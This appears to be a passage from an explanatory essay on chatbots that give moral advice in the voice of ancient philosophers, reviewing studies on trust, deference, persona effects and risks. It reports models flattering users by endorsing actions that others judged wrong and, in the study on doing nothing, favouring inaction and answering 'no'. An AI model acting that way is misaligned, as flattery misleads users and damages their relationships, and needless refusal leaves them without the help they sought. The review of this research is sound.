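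The main study tested how willing 642 new participants were to accept such advice. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both answers with labels showing who had written them, and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

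The researchers conclude that people become more accepting of AI advice once they see how good it is. This is plausible, but the question also changed. The first group said whose advice they would prefer, while the other groups said which answer was more useful. Someone could find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them shows that a label can move people's judgement of identical advice by about seven percentage points.

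Matching Appiah's style with one example probably didn't remove every difference in delivery. The researchers say that participants judged the substance of the advice and its expression together, and that future work should separate them. Terwiesch said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that an adviser who is skilled at persuasion can also persuade you that the advice is good.

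### Perhaps the advice really is better

All of these results have a simpler explanation, which is that readers preferred the machine's advice because it was better. It would be odd to dismiss this. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of moral argument, while the students wrote a few sentences for a class exercise. The Wharton experts had studied ethics or counselled people for a living, and they also rated GPT-4 about as highly as Appiah. Both models in these studies are now well behind the best, so current advice may be better still. (It may also be more polished, which doesn't help to separate the two explanations.)

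One result from Wharton suggests that readers sometimes prefer clear instructions to grand wording. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than the first group, which had read none. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

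But high ratings from strangers are weak evidence of good advice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people who read a dilemma quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had reached after long thought, and that we shouldn't assume their average judgement is more reliable than his. No one in these studies followed the advice and reported how it went.

Models' moral judgement also has known faults that a reader couldn't see from one answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which several models favoured doing nothing over acting, and tended to answer "no" rather than "yes" even when the two versions of a dilemma were logically identical. Each answer could have sounded sensible by itself. Formal evaluations may also miss such faults. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test models' ethics and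 found that the tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

Appiah suggested a third explanation in an email that Terwiesch described to Knowledge at Wharton, attributing the result partly to the AI's persuasiveness and partly to its having found a "cultural average". Advice close to what most people already believe will please most readers, whatever its style and whether or not it's right. Participants in the study by Aharoni and his colleagues agreed with GPT-4 more than with the students, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

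Much of what the Stoics believed is far from the modern cultural average, including the doctrine that losing your reputation is no loss. A chatbot that gave average modern advice in Marcus Aurelius's voice could therefore get better ratings than one that accurately reported what he thought.

### Changing only the tone

One recent experiment deliberately varied a chatbot's manner. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao conducted with 447 participants in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each participant first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either warm and supportive, with emojis, or formal, logical and efficient.

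Participants then read a moral dilemma, and the chatbot gave a scripted recommendation either to accept harm to one person to save more people or to refuse to cause harm. Lives were at stake in some dilemmas, and the possible harm was less serious in others.

The chatbot's manner alone had little effect on whether people saw it as capable of moral choice or moral feeling, because the effect depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more and credit it with more moral feeling. When lives were at stake, the formal chatbot seemed more capable of both moral choice and moral feeling, particularly if it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one.

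A chatbot that always sounds ancient might therefore suit some problems better than others. A solemn "Seneca" could seem appropriate to someone with a dying parent but slightly ridiculous to someone with a parking dispute. This is only a guess, because neither of Zhang and Zhao's chatbots sounded ancient, and participants rated the chatbot rather than the substance of its advice.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of an archaic or classical style on how people judge AI advice. Such an experiment would be simple. Researchers would write two pieces of plain advice for each of a few dozen everyday problems, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as a reason that doesn't support its conclusion. They would then rewrite each piece in the style of an ancient author in translation, giving four versions per problem.

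The difficult part is keeping the substance the same. In the example of the colleague who takes credit, the ancient version added a Stoic doctrine about why people do wrong. Independent checkers would therefore have to list the steps and reasons in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists differed. The versions should also be about the same length and shouldn't mention a philosopher, since a famous name might have its own effect.

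Each participant would see only one version of each problem and rate how sound and how useful the advice was. Let $R_{g,s}$ be the average rating of the good advice in style $s$, and $R_{b,s}$ the average rating of the flawed advice in the same style. The difference

$$D_s = R_{g,s} - R_{b,s}$$

measures how well readers tell good advice from bad in that style. If the ancient register raised both ratings by half a point, readers would be overrating all the advice, but $D$ would stay the same and they could still pick the better piece. If it raised only the rating of the flawed advice, $D$ would shrink, and the style would be hiding mistakes. That outcome would be much more worrying.

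The effect may well be small. If each person gave one rating, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They would need fewer if each person judged several problems. The study would probably cost no more than the Wharton one, so it's a little surprising that nobody has done it.

### A paraphrase test

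Users can roughly repeat this experiment on a single answer by rewriting it in plain words. Suppose a man asks "Marcus Aurelius" whether to lend his brother money for the third time. The reply in the first column is invented.

| The chatbot's line | In plain words | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| "Every river finds its own sea." | Things will turn out somehow. | Nothing, since this is true whatever he does |
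| "A brother is a limb of the same body." | Help him, because he's family. | A reason to help, though not necessarily with a loan |
| "Give as one who will not look back for the gift." | Only lend what you can afford to lose. | A useful condition |
| "He who fills a cracked jar carries water all his days." | Another loan won't fix whatever keeps going wrong. | A reason not to lend |

The four lines sound like a single piece of wisdom. In plain words, they contain a reason on each side and a sensible condition, but no answer on whether he should lend the money. The man might have thought Marcus had answered him, when he had chosen the line that matched what he already wanted to do.

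The test starts with rewriting each sentence as you would say it to a friend and crossing out anything that would be true whatever you decided. If a sentence has two reasonable paraphrases that would lead you to do different things, it isn't advice to do either. The last step is to read what remains as if an acquaintance had texted it to you. If you would have ignored it from them, the style was probably much of the reason the advice seemed good.

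It's best to write the paraphrase down. The students in Pennycook's study were told to think about what each meaningless statement might mean, and they still found the statements somewhat profound. A charitable reader can usually find a possible meaning easily. The effect of rhyme weakened when people were instead cautioned to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded. That gives the paraphrase test some indirect support, but nobody has tried the test with philosopher chatbots.

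A second chatbot can paraphrase the advice, preferably in a new conversation without the persona. It may add meaning to an empty sentence, though, so it should help to ask it to mark any sentence that neither suggests an action nor gives a reason.

The test doesn't show whether the advice is right, or whether Marcus would have agreed with it. It can also lead people to undervalue a good sentence. Marcus wrote reminders to himself, and a line that someone remembers in the middle of an argument may be more useful than a plain instruction they have forgotten. The line is therefore worth keeping if its advice still seems sound in plain words.

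## Do people follow advice more when a philosopher's name is on it?

Rewriting a reply in plain words doesn't remove the philosopher's name. The man who asked about lending his brother money could paraphrase every line and still assume that Marcus Aurelius would know. Researchers have tested whether people are more likely to accept AI-written advice when it is labeled as a philosopher's, but they used a philosopher nobody had heard of.

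### Deference and reasons

Deference means accepting advice because of who seems to give it, not because of the reasons offered. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) explains the difference with two cases. If a prominent physicist says that matter has more than four phases, we believe it without checking, because the physicist seems to know. If a friend says that an expensive mountain bike is a bad buy, we may not be convinced until the friend reminds us that we only want to ride five flat miles to work. Then we can see for ourselves that the bike is a bad buy, and the friend's knowledge of bikes no longer matters.

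People often follow advice both for its reasons and because of who seems to have given it. The woman with the quarrel might speak to her colleague privately partly because she sees that a public complaint would embarrass them both, and partly because Marcus seems to recommend it. The reasons were enough if she would still go after learning that Marcus never said it, and she was deferring if she would still go when the reply gave no reasons.

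Deferring to others is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but many philosophers are suspicious of it in moral matters. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a priest or a professor says so doesn't understand why it would be wrong, and gets no practice in judging the next case. But a person who knows that anger is distorting their judgement may do well to rely on someone else's for a while.

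A further problem with a philosopher chatbot is that the woman would be relying on Marcus's credibility, though he didn't give the advice. Good reasons avoid this problem because they are just as good whoever wrote them.

To measure what a name does, researchers need people who receive opposite advice under the same name. Let $J(\text{for}, n)$ be the average judgement of people whom an adviser called $n$ tells to do something, and $J(\text{against}, n)$ the average among people whom the same adviser tells not to. The gap

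$$G(n) = J(\text{for}, n) - J(\text{against}, n)$$

shows how far the advice moves people. The effect of the name is then $G(\text{philosopher}) - G(\text{AI})$. Ratings of trust don't come into this calculation, and they turn out to behave quite differently.

### A philosopher called Frederick Shields

Landes and colleagues used six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. For each dilemma, the language model GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favour of the generous option and four in favour of the selfish one.

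Each of the 189 British participants saw advice in only one direction and under only one label, which gave the source as either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous) to mark what should be done.

People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read generous advice. This gap differed by only about 2 points between ChatGPT and the philosopher Shields, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). But people rated Shields's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and Shields as more trustworthy, although only when the advice was generous.

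The table gives partial eta squared, the share of variation in each rating explained by the label or by the direction of the advice, after setting aside the other factors.

| What participants rated | Philosopher or ChatGPT | Generous or selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the adviser | 4% | 27% |
| Reliability of the adviser's moral advice | 3% | 34% |
| Quality of the advice | No clear effect | 39% |

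What the adviser recommended therefore mattered far more than who the adviser was, even for ratings of the adviser.

The researchers conclude that the two labels were equally persuasive, but their data are too imprecise to show this. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 13 points in one direction to about 9 in the other. The advice moved people by only about 13 points, so the philosopher's name could have made it considerably more or less influential without the experiment detecting the effect.

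### An adviser with a terrible record

A famous name partly signals a reputation for having been right before. In a second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues tested whether giving an AI adviser a good or bad reputation changed its influence.

Participants first judged a dilemma, then tried out a system called AdviceAI, which was actually GPT-4o instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to tell a manager that co-workers were taking credit for their work, the useful version suggested a private meeting and specific examples of the participant's contributions. Another participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, and the useless version recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plants.

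Participants noticed the difference. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. AdviceAI then appeared to give everyone a sensible piece of advice from the first experiment, and participants judged the dilemma again. The researchers' statistical model gives these average changes:

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
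|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |

The two rows don't differ reliably. People who had just read about potted plants moved at least as far as everyone else, although they said they were much less willing to follow AdviceAI. One sensible answer also raised the useless version's quality rating from −33 to about 1.

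If a very bad record reduces an adviser's influence so little, a very good one may not increase it much. However, ChatGPT's advice had clearly influenced people on both dilemmas in the first experiment, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be on a typical problem.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

These results could mean that people ignore who the adviser is because they are weighing the reasons. A third experiment, with 663 people, tested this by varying the reasons while AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. Some participants read the original arguments. Others read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, added to make up the length. The rest read absurd arguments, for instance that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

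| Support for the selfish recommendation | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons wasn't statistically significant. (The 10 is calculated from the published averages.) Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing is obviously wrong. They hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, so they treat that result cautiously.

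Another possible explanation for the bare recommendation's success is that participants supplied the argument themselves instead of deferring to anybody. The neutral summary mentioned both prices, so anyone could see that selling the laptop online would bring in an extra $100. A better test would use recommendations whose reasons readers couldn't easily guess. The sample was also planned to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a small advantage for good reasons.

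Participants' accounts didn't match their behaviour. They said good reasons made them rethink more than a bare recommendation did, but their answers hardly differed between the two. Most also denied that the AI had affected their answer.

If the researchers are right, people defer to the recommendation rather than to the name attached to it. Someone who follows a bare instruction from "Marcus" might have followed the same instruction from plain ChatGPT.

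### A stranger on a bridge

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found a similar pattern with a much more extreme problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing the stranger would be wrong.

Participants read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, then gave their own view. The advice came in eight versions, varying in whether it was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". ChatGPT had written every version in December 2022. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

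| Adviser | Approved of pushing when the advice was for it | Approved when the advice was against it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Removing the reasons made no detectable difference under either label. The researchers also report no significant difference between the moral adviser and ChatGPT, but this result is less convincing because the gap in approval between advice for and against was wider for the moral adviser, both with reasons and without them. It was also wider in the team's 2023 study of the same dilemma, where 72% approved when a moral adviser was in favour and 17% when the adviser was against, compared with 63% and 25% for ChatGPT.

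In the newer study, the human label widened the gap by nearly 10 points on average, with a margin of error about as large. The label may well have a modest effect on people's judgements.

As with Frederick Shields, the label clearly affected ratings. On average, participants rated the moral adviser's moral authority at 2.91 out of 6 and ChatGPT's at 2.28. They also found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, although it influenced them no more.

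Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant enough to welcome any way out, and that they justify their choice afterwards. As evidence, they cite the ratings of participants who followed the advice. Those who got reasoned advice from ChatGPT rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, while those who got the same advice from the moral adviser rated it 3.79. The researchers think the first group gave higher ratings to make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority.

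But people who follow a chatbot may differ from people who follow a moral adviser, for example by being more impressed with the argument. Random assignment doesn't remove that problem, because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Among all participants, the two ratings were closer, at 3.95 and 3.76. The more cautious journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

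By the time the researchers wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT no longer gave a definite answer to this dilemma. That doesn't matter much here, because they were studying readers rather than the model. A more serious limit is that few people ask a chatbot about trolley problems, so the laptop experiments are a better guide to everyday advice.

### Trusting people more than machines

People may call an AI untrustworthy and still do what it recommends, because "trust" covers several things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived trustworthiness, a judgement about the adviser's qualities, from trust, a willingness to rely on the adviser, and trusting behaviour, which is actually relying on it, for example by changing one's mind. The usual model has each leading to the next, but that may not always happen.

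There is good evidence that people prefer human moral advisers when asked. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 British participants read the same recommendations and justifications, attributed to either human experts or AI systems. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following it. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future, as if it had been right by luck.

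Participants also trusted advisers less, whether human or AI, when they recommended killing one person to save others. A philosopher's name might therefore increase or reduce trust, depending on what the philosopher is known for. A chatbot that speaks as Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian, could meet some distrust as well as benefit from his prestige.

Soldiers made similar comments in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who followed the robot adviser gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths, rather than trust in the machine. The laptop experiments make it hard to know how far to believe such explanations.

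The largest study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens et al., 2026), measured trust and changes of mind in 6,896 people across 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI advisers, but they still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. According to Everett and colleagues, human and AI advice moved their judgements by similar amounts. The AI was more influential when it appealed to duties and rules than when it appealed to the best overall outcome.

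In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation of four studies, Wolff (2026) showed participants advice from a person and a machine together, since a preference for human advisers should be easiest to see when the two disagree. When the advice conflicted, people chose according to what it was and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for either source. But participants who felt similar to the human adviser were more likely to take that adviser's side. Someone who recognises their own worries in the *Meditations* might also feel similar to Marcus, although Wolff's advisers weren't philosophers of the past.

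Labels seem to affect which answer people say they prefer. In the comparison with Appiah's newspaper column, preference for the AI's answers fell by about seven percentage points when the sources were revealed. But people were judging which answer was more useful, not deciding what to do.

The experiments that assigned labels at random found much smaller effects on judgement than *A moral Turing test* appears to show, and they are better evidence about what a label does. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 participants guessed whether a person or a language model had written each moral judgement, and also said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with judgements they believed were the machine's, whoever had written them. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so participants may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to a machine. In the hardest dilemmas, they agreed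 more with the model's answers than with people's, while tending to credit the answers they liked to humans.

### Prestige and old age

Names probably matter sometimes. Landes and colleagues themselves cite a 2004 review of five decades of research, which found that credible sources are generally more persuasive.

An experiment published in 1981 by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman suggests when a prestigious source is more persuasive. They told students about a proposal to make everyone pass a new exam before graduating. Some students thought the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others thought it came from a high-school class. The source made more difference to students who thought the exam was ten years away, while the quality of the arguments made more difference to those who thought they would have to take it themselves.

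Someone with a real quarrel at work would therefore probably pay more attention to the reasons for the advice and less to the name attached to it. Participants in the laptop experiment were judging somebody else's problem, so we would expect a name to be more likely to influence them.

A name may matter most when readers have nothing else to judge. In 2022, Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless but impressive-sounding statements, generated by one of the websites Pennycook's team had used. Each participant saw one statement attributed to a scientist and one attributed to a spiritual guru. About 76% rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. The scientist's advantage was smaller among more religious participants, so a name's effect depends partly on what the reader already respects.

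It isn't clear whether people would treat Marcus Aurelius more like the scientist or the guru. Keen readers of Stoicism would probably find him more credible than people unfamiliar with it would. The result also suggests that his name would add more credibility to a line like "Every river finds its own sea" than to the suggestion to speak to a colleague in private, which readers can assess for themselves.

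Age can also add to a claim's appeal. In *Longer Is Better* (2010), Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall gave people the same description of acupuncture but varied how long it had supposedly existed, from 250 to 2,000 years. People rated it more favourably the older they thought it was. The researchers found similar effects for a painting and a piece of chocolate.

It can be reasonable to favour old practices, because a practice that has lasted for centuries has had more chances to fail. An ancient philosopher's own texts have lasted that long. Advice a chatbot has just generated has not, and putting the philosopher's name on it wrongly suggests that it has.

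Both experiments collected ratings and didn't require anyone to act, such as by giving up $100 or confronting a colleague. In the studies of AI advice, a better rating didn't reliably mean more influence.

### What a famous ancient name might add

On present evidence, falsely crediting AI advice to a philosopher can make people trust the adviser more, without a measured rise in how far they follow the advice. No published study appears to have tested the effect of crediting AI-written advice to a famous ancient philosopher. Frederick Shields, the philosopher credited with the advice, had a doctorate but was not famous. Participants also thought he was a living person who had written the advice, whereas most users of a philosopher chatbot know that a machine is writing in the voice of, for example, Marcus Aurelius. That knowledge could weaken the effect of the name, while Marcus's fame could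 strengthen it.

Extra trust could still make people more likely to ask for advice. The experiments couldn't detect this effect because every participant received advice. When Meincke's team asked people whose advice they would want, they chose the AI only about a quarter of the time. If "Marcus Aurelius" attracts people who would never ask ChatGPT about a divorce, the name increases the influence of AI advice even if each reply is no more persuasive.

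Researchers could test both possibilities by adding a third label, "ChatGPT answering as Marcus Aurelius", to the laptop experiment. Judging by the precision of the original, they would need roughly 2,800 participants for each pair of labels compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a name effect of 4 points. That is about fifteen times as many as Landes's team had. A separate group should choose an adviser before seeing any advice, since the name may have its largest effect on that choice.

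## When does relying on these answers do harm?

The experiment with the invented philosopher Frederick Shields suggests that a philosopher's name increases people's trust in advice more than the advice's influence on them. If so, the harm a philosopher chatbot does will depend mostly on what it advises and how often people ask. Its advice may not suit the user, or may repeat an ancient view that is dangerous or wrong. The advice may also reflect the language model's tendencies more than the philosopher's thinking. Someone who asks often may get out of practice at judging for themselves.

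Experiments provide good evidence of how the models behave, but there is much less evidence about the rest, and nearly all the evidence concerns AI advice in general. None of these studies documents an injury from a philosopher chatbot, but none looked for one, so we can conclude little from that. Lawsuits over companion chatbots also tell us little about philosopher chatbots, because companies design companion chatbots for long emotional relationships.

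### Advice to endure

Stoic writers often tell people to put up with things. In section 30 of the *Enchiridion*, Epictetus says that a son should give way to his father and bear it when his father insults or hits him. He answers the objection that this father is a bad one by saying that nature gave the son a father, not a good father. A chatbot could accurately repeat this advice to a teenager whose father beats him, and following it could get him badly hurt.

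Illness and debt raise the same problem. Epictetus also says that illness is an obstacle to the body but not to the will. That might comfort someone with a chronic condition, but someone who has put off seeing a doctor about a lump could take it as a reason to wait longer. Seneca tells Lucilius that the poor man is the one who wants more, not the one who has too little. Lucilius was an imperial official, whereas a person with three overdue loans needs to know which one to pay first. (Seneca was usually on the other side of such transactions. According to the historian Cassius Dio, he had lent 40 million sesterces in Britain and called it all in at once.)

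The Stoics thought it reasonable to pursue health and safety, so a well-informed Stoic could instead tell the teenager to leave and the worried patient to see a doctor. But popular writing often presents Stoicism as endurance, and a model learns about Marcus Aurelius partly from that writing.

The chatbot also has only what the user types to go on. "My husband gets upset when I see my friends" could describe a mild disagreement or a man who controls where his wife goes. Advice to be patient might be fine in the first marriage but would be dangerous in the second. A friend would probably ask which it was, or would already know.

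In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That figure covers all Claude use, about 40% of which is software development. The rate is probably higher on a site that lists workplace bullying and family fights among its topics.

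No one appears to have published a test of how often philosopher chatbots miss signs of danger. The model's training should help, since companies teach general chatbots to recognise abuse and suggest outside help. We don't know how well that training works when the chatbot is told to answer as a second-century Stoic.

### When a faithful answer is a bad one

Some ancient views would be bad advice for anyone, however well the chatbot understood the user. The table gives three cases.

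| What the user raises | What the ancient sources support | What a careful maker would want |
|---|---|---|
| Despair, with "Seneca" | In some circumstances a wise person may reasonably choose death | Concern for the user, and a quick route to human help |
| How to treat a servant, with "Aristotle" | Some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master | Treat the servant as an equal |
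| Trouble sleeping, with "Marcus Aurelius" | His doctor, Galen, gave him theriac, a remedy containing opium and viper's flesh | Ordinary modern advice, and a doctor if the trouble lasts |

The maker of a Seneca chatbot can find passages in his letters that discourage suicide. In Letter 78, he tells Lucilius that illness once made him think of ending his life, that he decided against it for the sake of his elderly father, and that simply living is sometimes an act of courage. In Letter 24, he warns against a craving for death. A chatbot that drew only on these passages would quote Seneca's real words but give a misleading account of his philosophy, because the maker would have chosen the passages for a modern reason. When a user is at risk, protecting them obviously matters more than representing Seneca accurately, and there is a good case for dropping his voice altogether.

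Aristotle, the best-known ancient defender of slavery, argues at length in the first book of the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He also reports that other people of his time thought slavery unjust, so we can't excuse him by saying that nobody had raised the objection. A chatbot playing him can either defend slavery or reject it and misrepresent his view.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that machines that made our moral decisions for us would freeze morality at the time of their design. A machine designed in the nineteenth century could have preserved that century's common views about slavery and the role of women. Their paper isn't about philosopher chatbots, but the same problem would apply to a chatbot strictly faithful to Aristotle, whose views are more than two thousand years older.

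Makers rarely advertise that being faithful to an ancient philosopher can mean reproducing his acceptance of slavery. Stoa promises that its thinkers speak "inside their own lifetime". Marcus Aurelius owned slaves all his life, and the *Meditations* never questions slavery.

Ancient medicine is probably the least dangerous of the three cases, because a current model is very unlikely to recommend remedies such as viper's flesh. Still, health made up the largest share of the personal guidance that people sought from Claude. A "Marcus" chatbot that gives sensible modern advice on sleep might lead a user to think the advice came from the Stoics.

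So a safe chatbot has to depart from its author's views while keeping the author's name. Users then learn a version of Aristotle that leaves out his worst argument. A philosopher who never says anything repellent also seems wiser than the real one was, so users may trust him more on other subjects than his works justify, though nobody has tested whether they do.

### The model's own habits

Even when the ancient author's advice would be useful, the underlying model may give different advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from three leading models with advice from people on Reddit in 1,280 situations. The Reddit posts come from 13 forums and cover subjects including debt, infidelity, depression and domestic violence. The human advice is the top-rated comment on each post.

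A language model then judged each reply on two scales. One ran from challenging to soothing. The other measured whether the reply supported a realistic view of the situation and the person's own ability to choose. Together, the scales gave five types of adviser:

- A Healer supports the person and helps them think.
- A Stoic challenges the person constructively.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
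- An Enabler comforts without helping the person to see clearly or choose.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

"Stoic" here does not refer to the ancient school, and the researchers didn't test any philosopher persona. An answer that draws heavily on Epictetus could be classed as a Healer, an Enabler or a Doomer on these scales.

GPT-5.4-nano, used as the judge, classified between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies as Healers, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The size of the gap changed considerably when the researchers repeated the test with two other judges.

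| Judge | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 78.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14.5% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

All three judges' ratings show that the models gave Healer replies far more often than people did, but the judges differ on whether the models gave almost nothing else. The headline range of 91 to 99.8% therefore depends on one judge. On the second scale, GPT-5.4-nano's ratings also exactly matched a researcher's only 47% of the time, though they were usually within one step.

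The team summarised variety as an "effective number" of adviser types. If $p_k$ is the share of replies of type $k$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

This is 1 if every reply is of the same type and 5 if all the types are equally common. With the original judge, it was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

People adapted their replies to the situation. Healers made up 74% of human replies on the domestic violence forum, but only 7% when the poster had asked whether they were in the wrong and the forum had decided that they were. For GPT-5.1, the share was at least 98.9% in every context.

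A reassuring Healer reply is a problem when the person needs to hear that they behaved badly. Healer replies aren't bad in themselves, and more variety isn't necessarily better. The original judge classed about a fifth of the human replies as Doomers, and top-rated Reddit comments can be popular for being cruel or funny.

Much of the reassurance seems to come from post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, the share of Healers rose from 26.9% before post-training to 74.0% after it. A chatbot playing Seneca could therefore be reassuring for reasons unrelated to Seneca. We don't yet know whether a persona prompt would change these proportions, but it would be easy to test by giving the same 1,280 posts to a model playing Seneca.

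Training a chatbot on blunt human advice to make a sterner Epictetus may teach it his rudeness without teaching it what he used rudeness for. Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo on such advice, and it often went wrong. When the human had challenged the poster constructively, between 57% and 68% of the trained models' replies were Doomers. People with experience of giving advice ranked the trained models above the original only about a quarter of the time.

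#### Taking the user's side

Reassurance does more harm when the user is in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

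The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the participant had done. Participants whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

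The other two experiments used invented conflicts and found larger effects. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own.

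In one experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of advice in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Neither the style nor the stated source detectably changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Giving the advice in an ancient philosopher's voice probably wouldn't protect users either, though nobody has tested this.

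The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. That could be a particular problem for a Stoic persona, since calm detachment is a large part of its appeal. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair" when the models were only repeating the participants' own views. Participants also rated the sycophantic advice as better and were more willing to use the models again.

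Stoic ideas are easily used for this kind of flattery. Suppose a man has shouted at his sister over dinner and asks an "Epictetus" chatbot whether he needs to apologise. It could answer that her opinion of him isn't in his power and that he should be at peace with himself. Every phrase has some basis in the *Enchiridion*, but the advice excuses his behaviour. Epictetus thought that we owe duties to our relatives however they behave, and that whether we lose our temper is up to us.

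#### Doing nothing

The bias towards inaction that Dolan reported comes from a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The team gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

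The wording of a question also affected the answers. The team adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about each choice in two opposite ways, so that "yes" to one question meant the same as "no" to the other. People's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points because the models tended to say no to both.

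These biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Dolan reports that the team compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The one trained for general chatbot use showed strong biases, but the version without that training and the one trained on data from psychology experiments didn't. The team examined only the models' advice, so the study can't show how much the biases affect the people who ask for it.

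The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old. Lee and colleagues used philosophical personas to select 218 paired dilemmas, then tested eight models on them without personas. The models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma between 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B) of the time. In each of the three families with two sizes of model, the larger one did better. For example, the rate was 49% for the smaller Llama model and 11% for the larger one.

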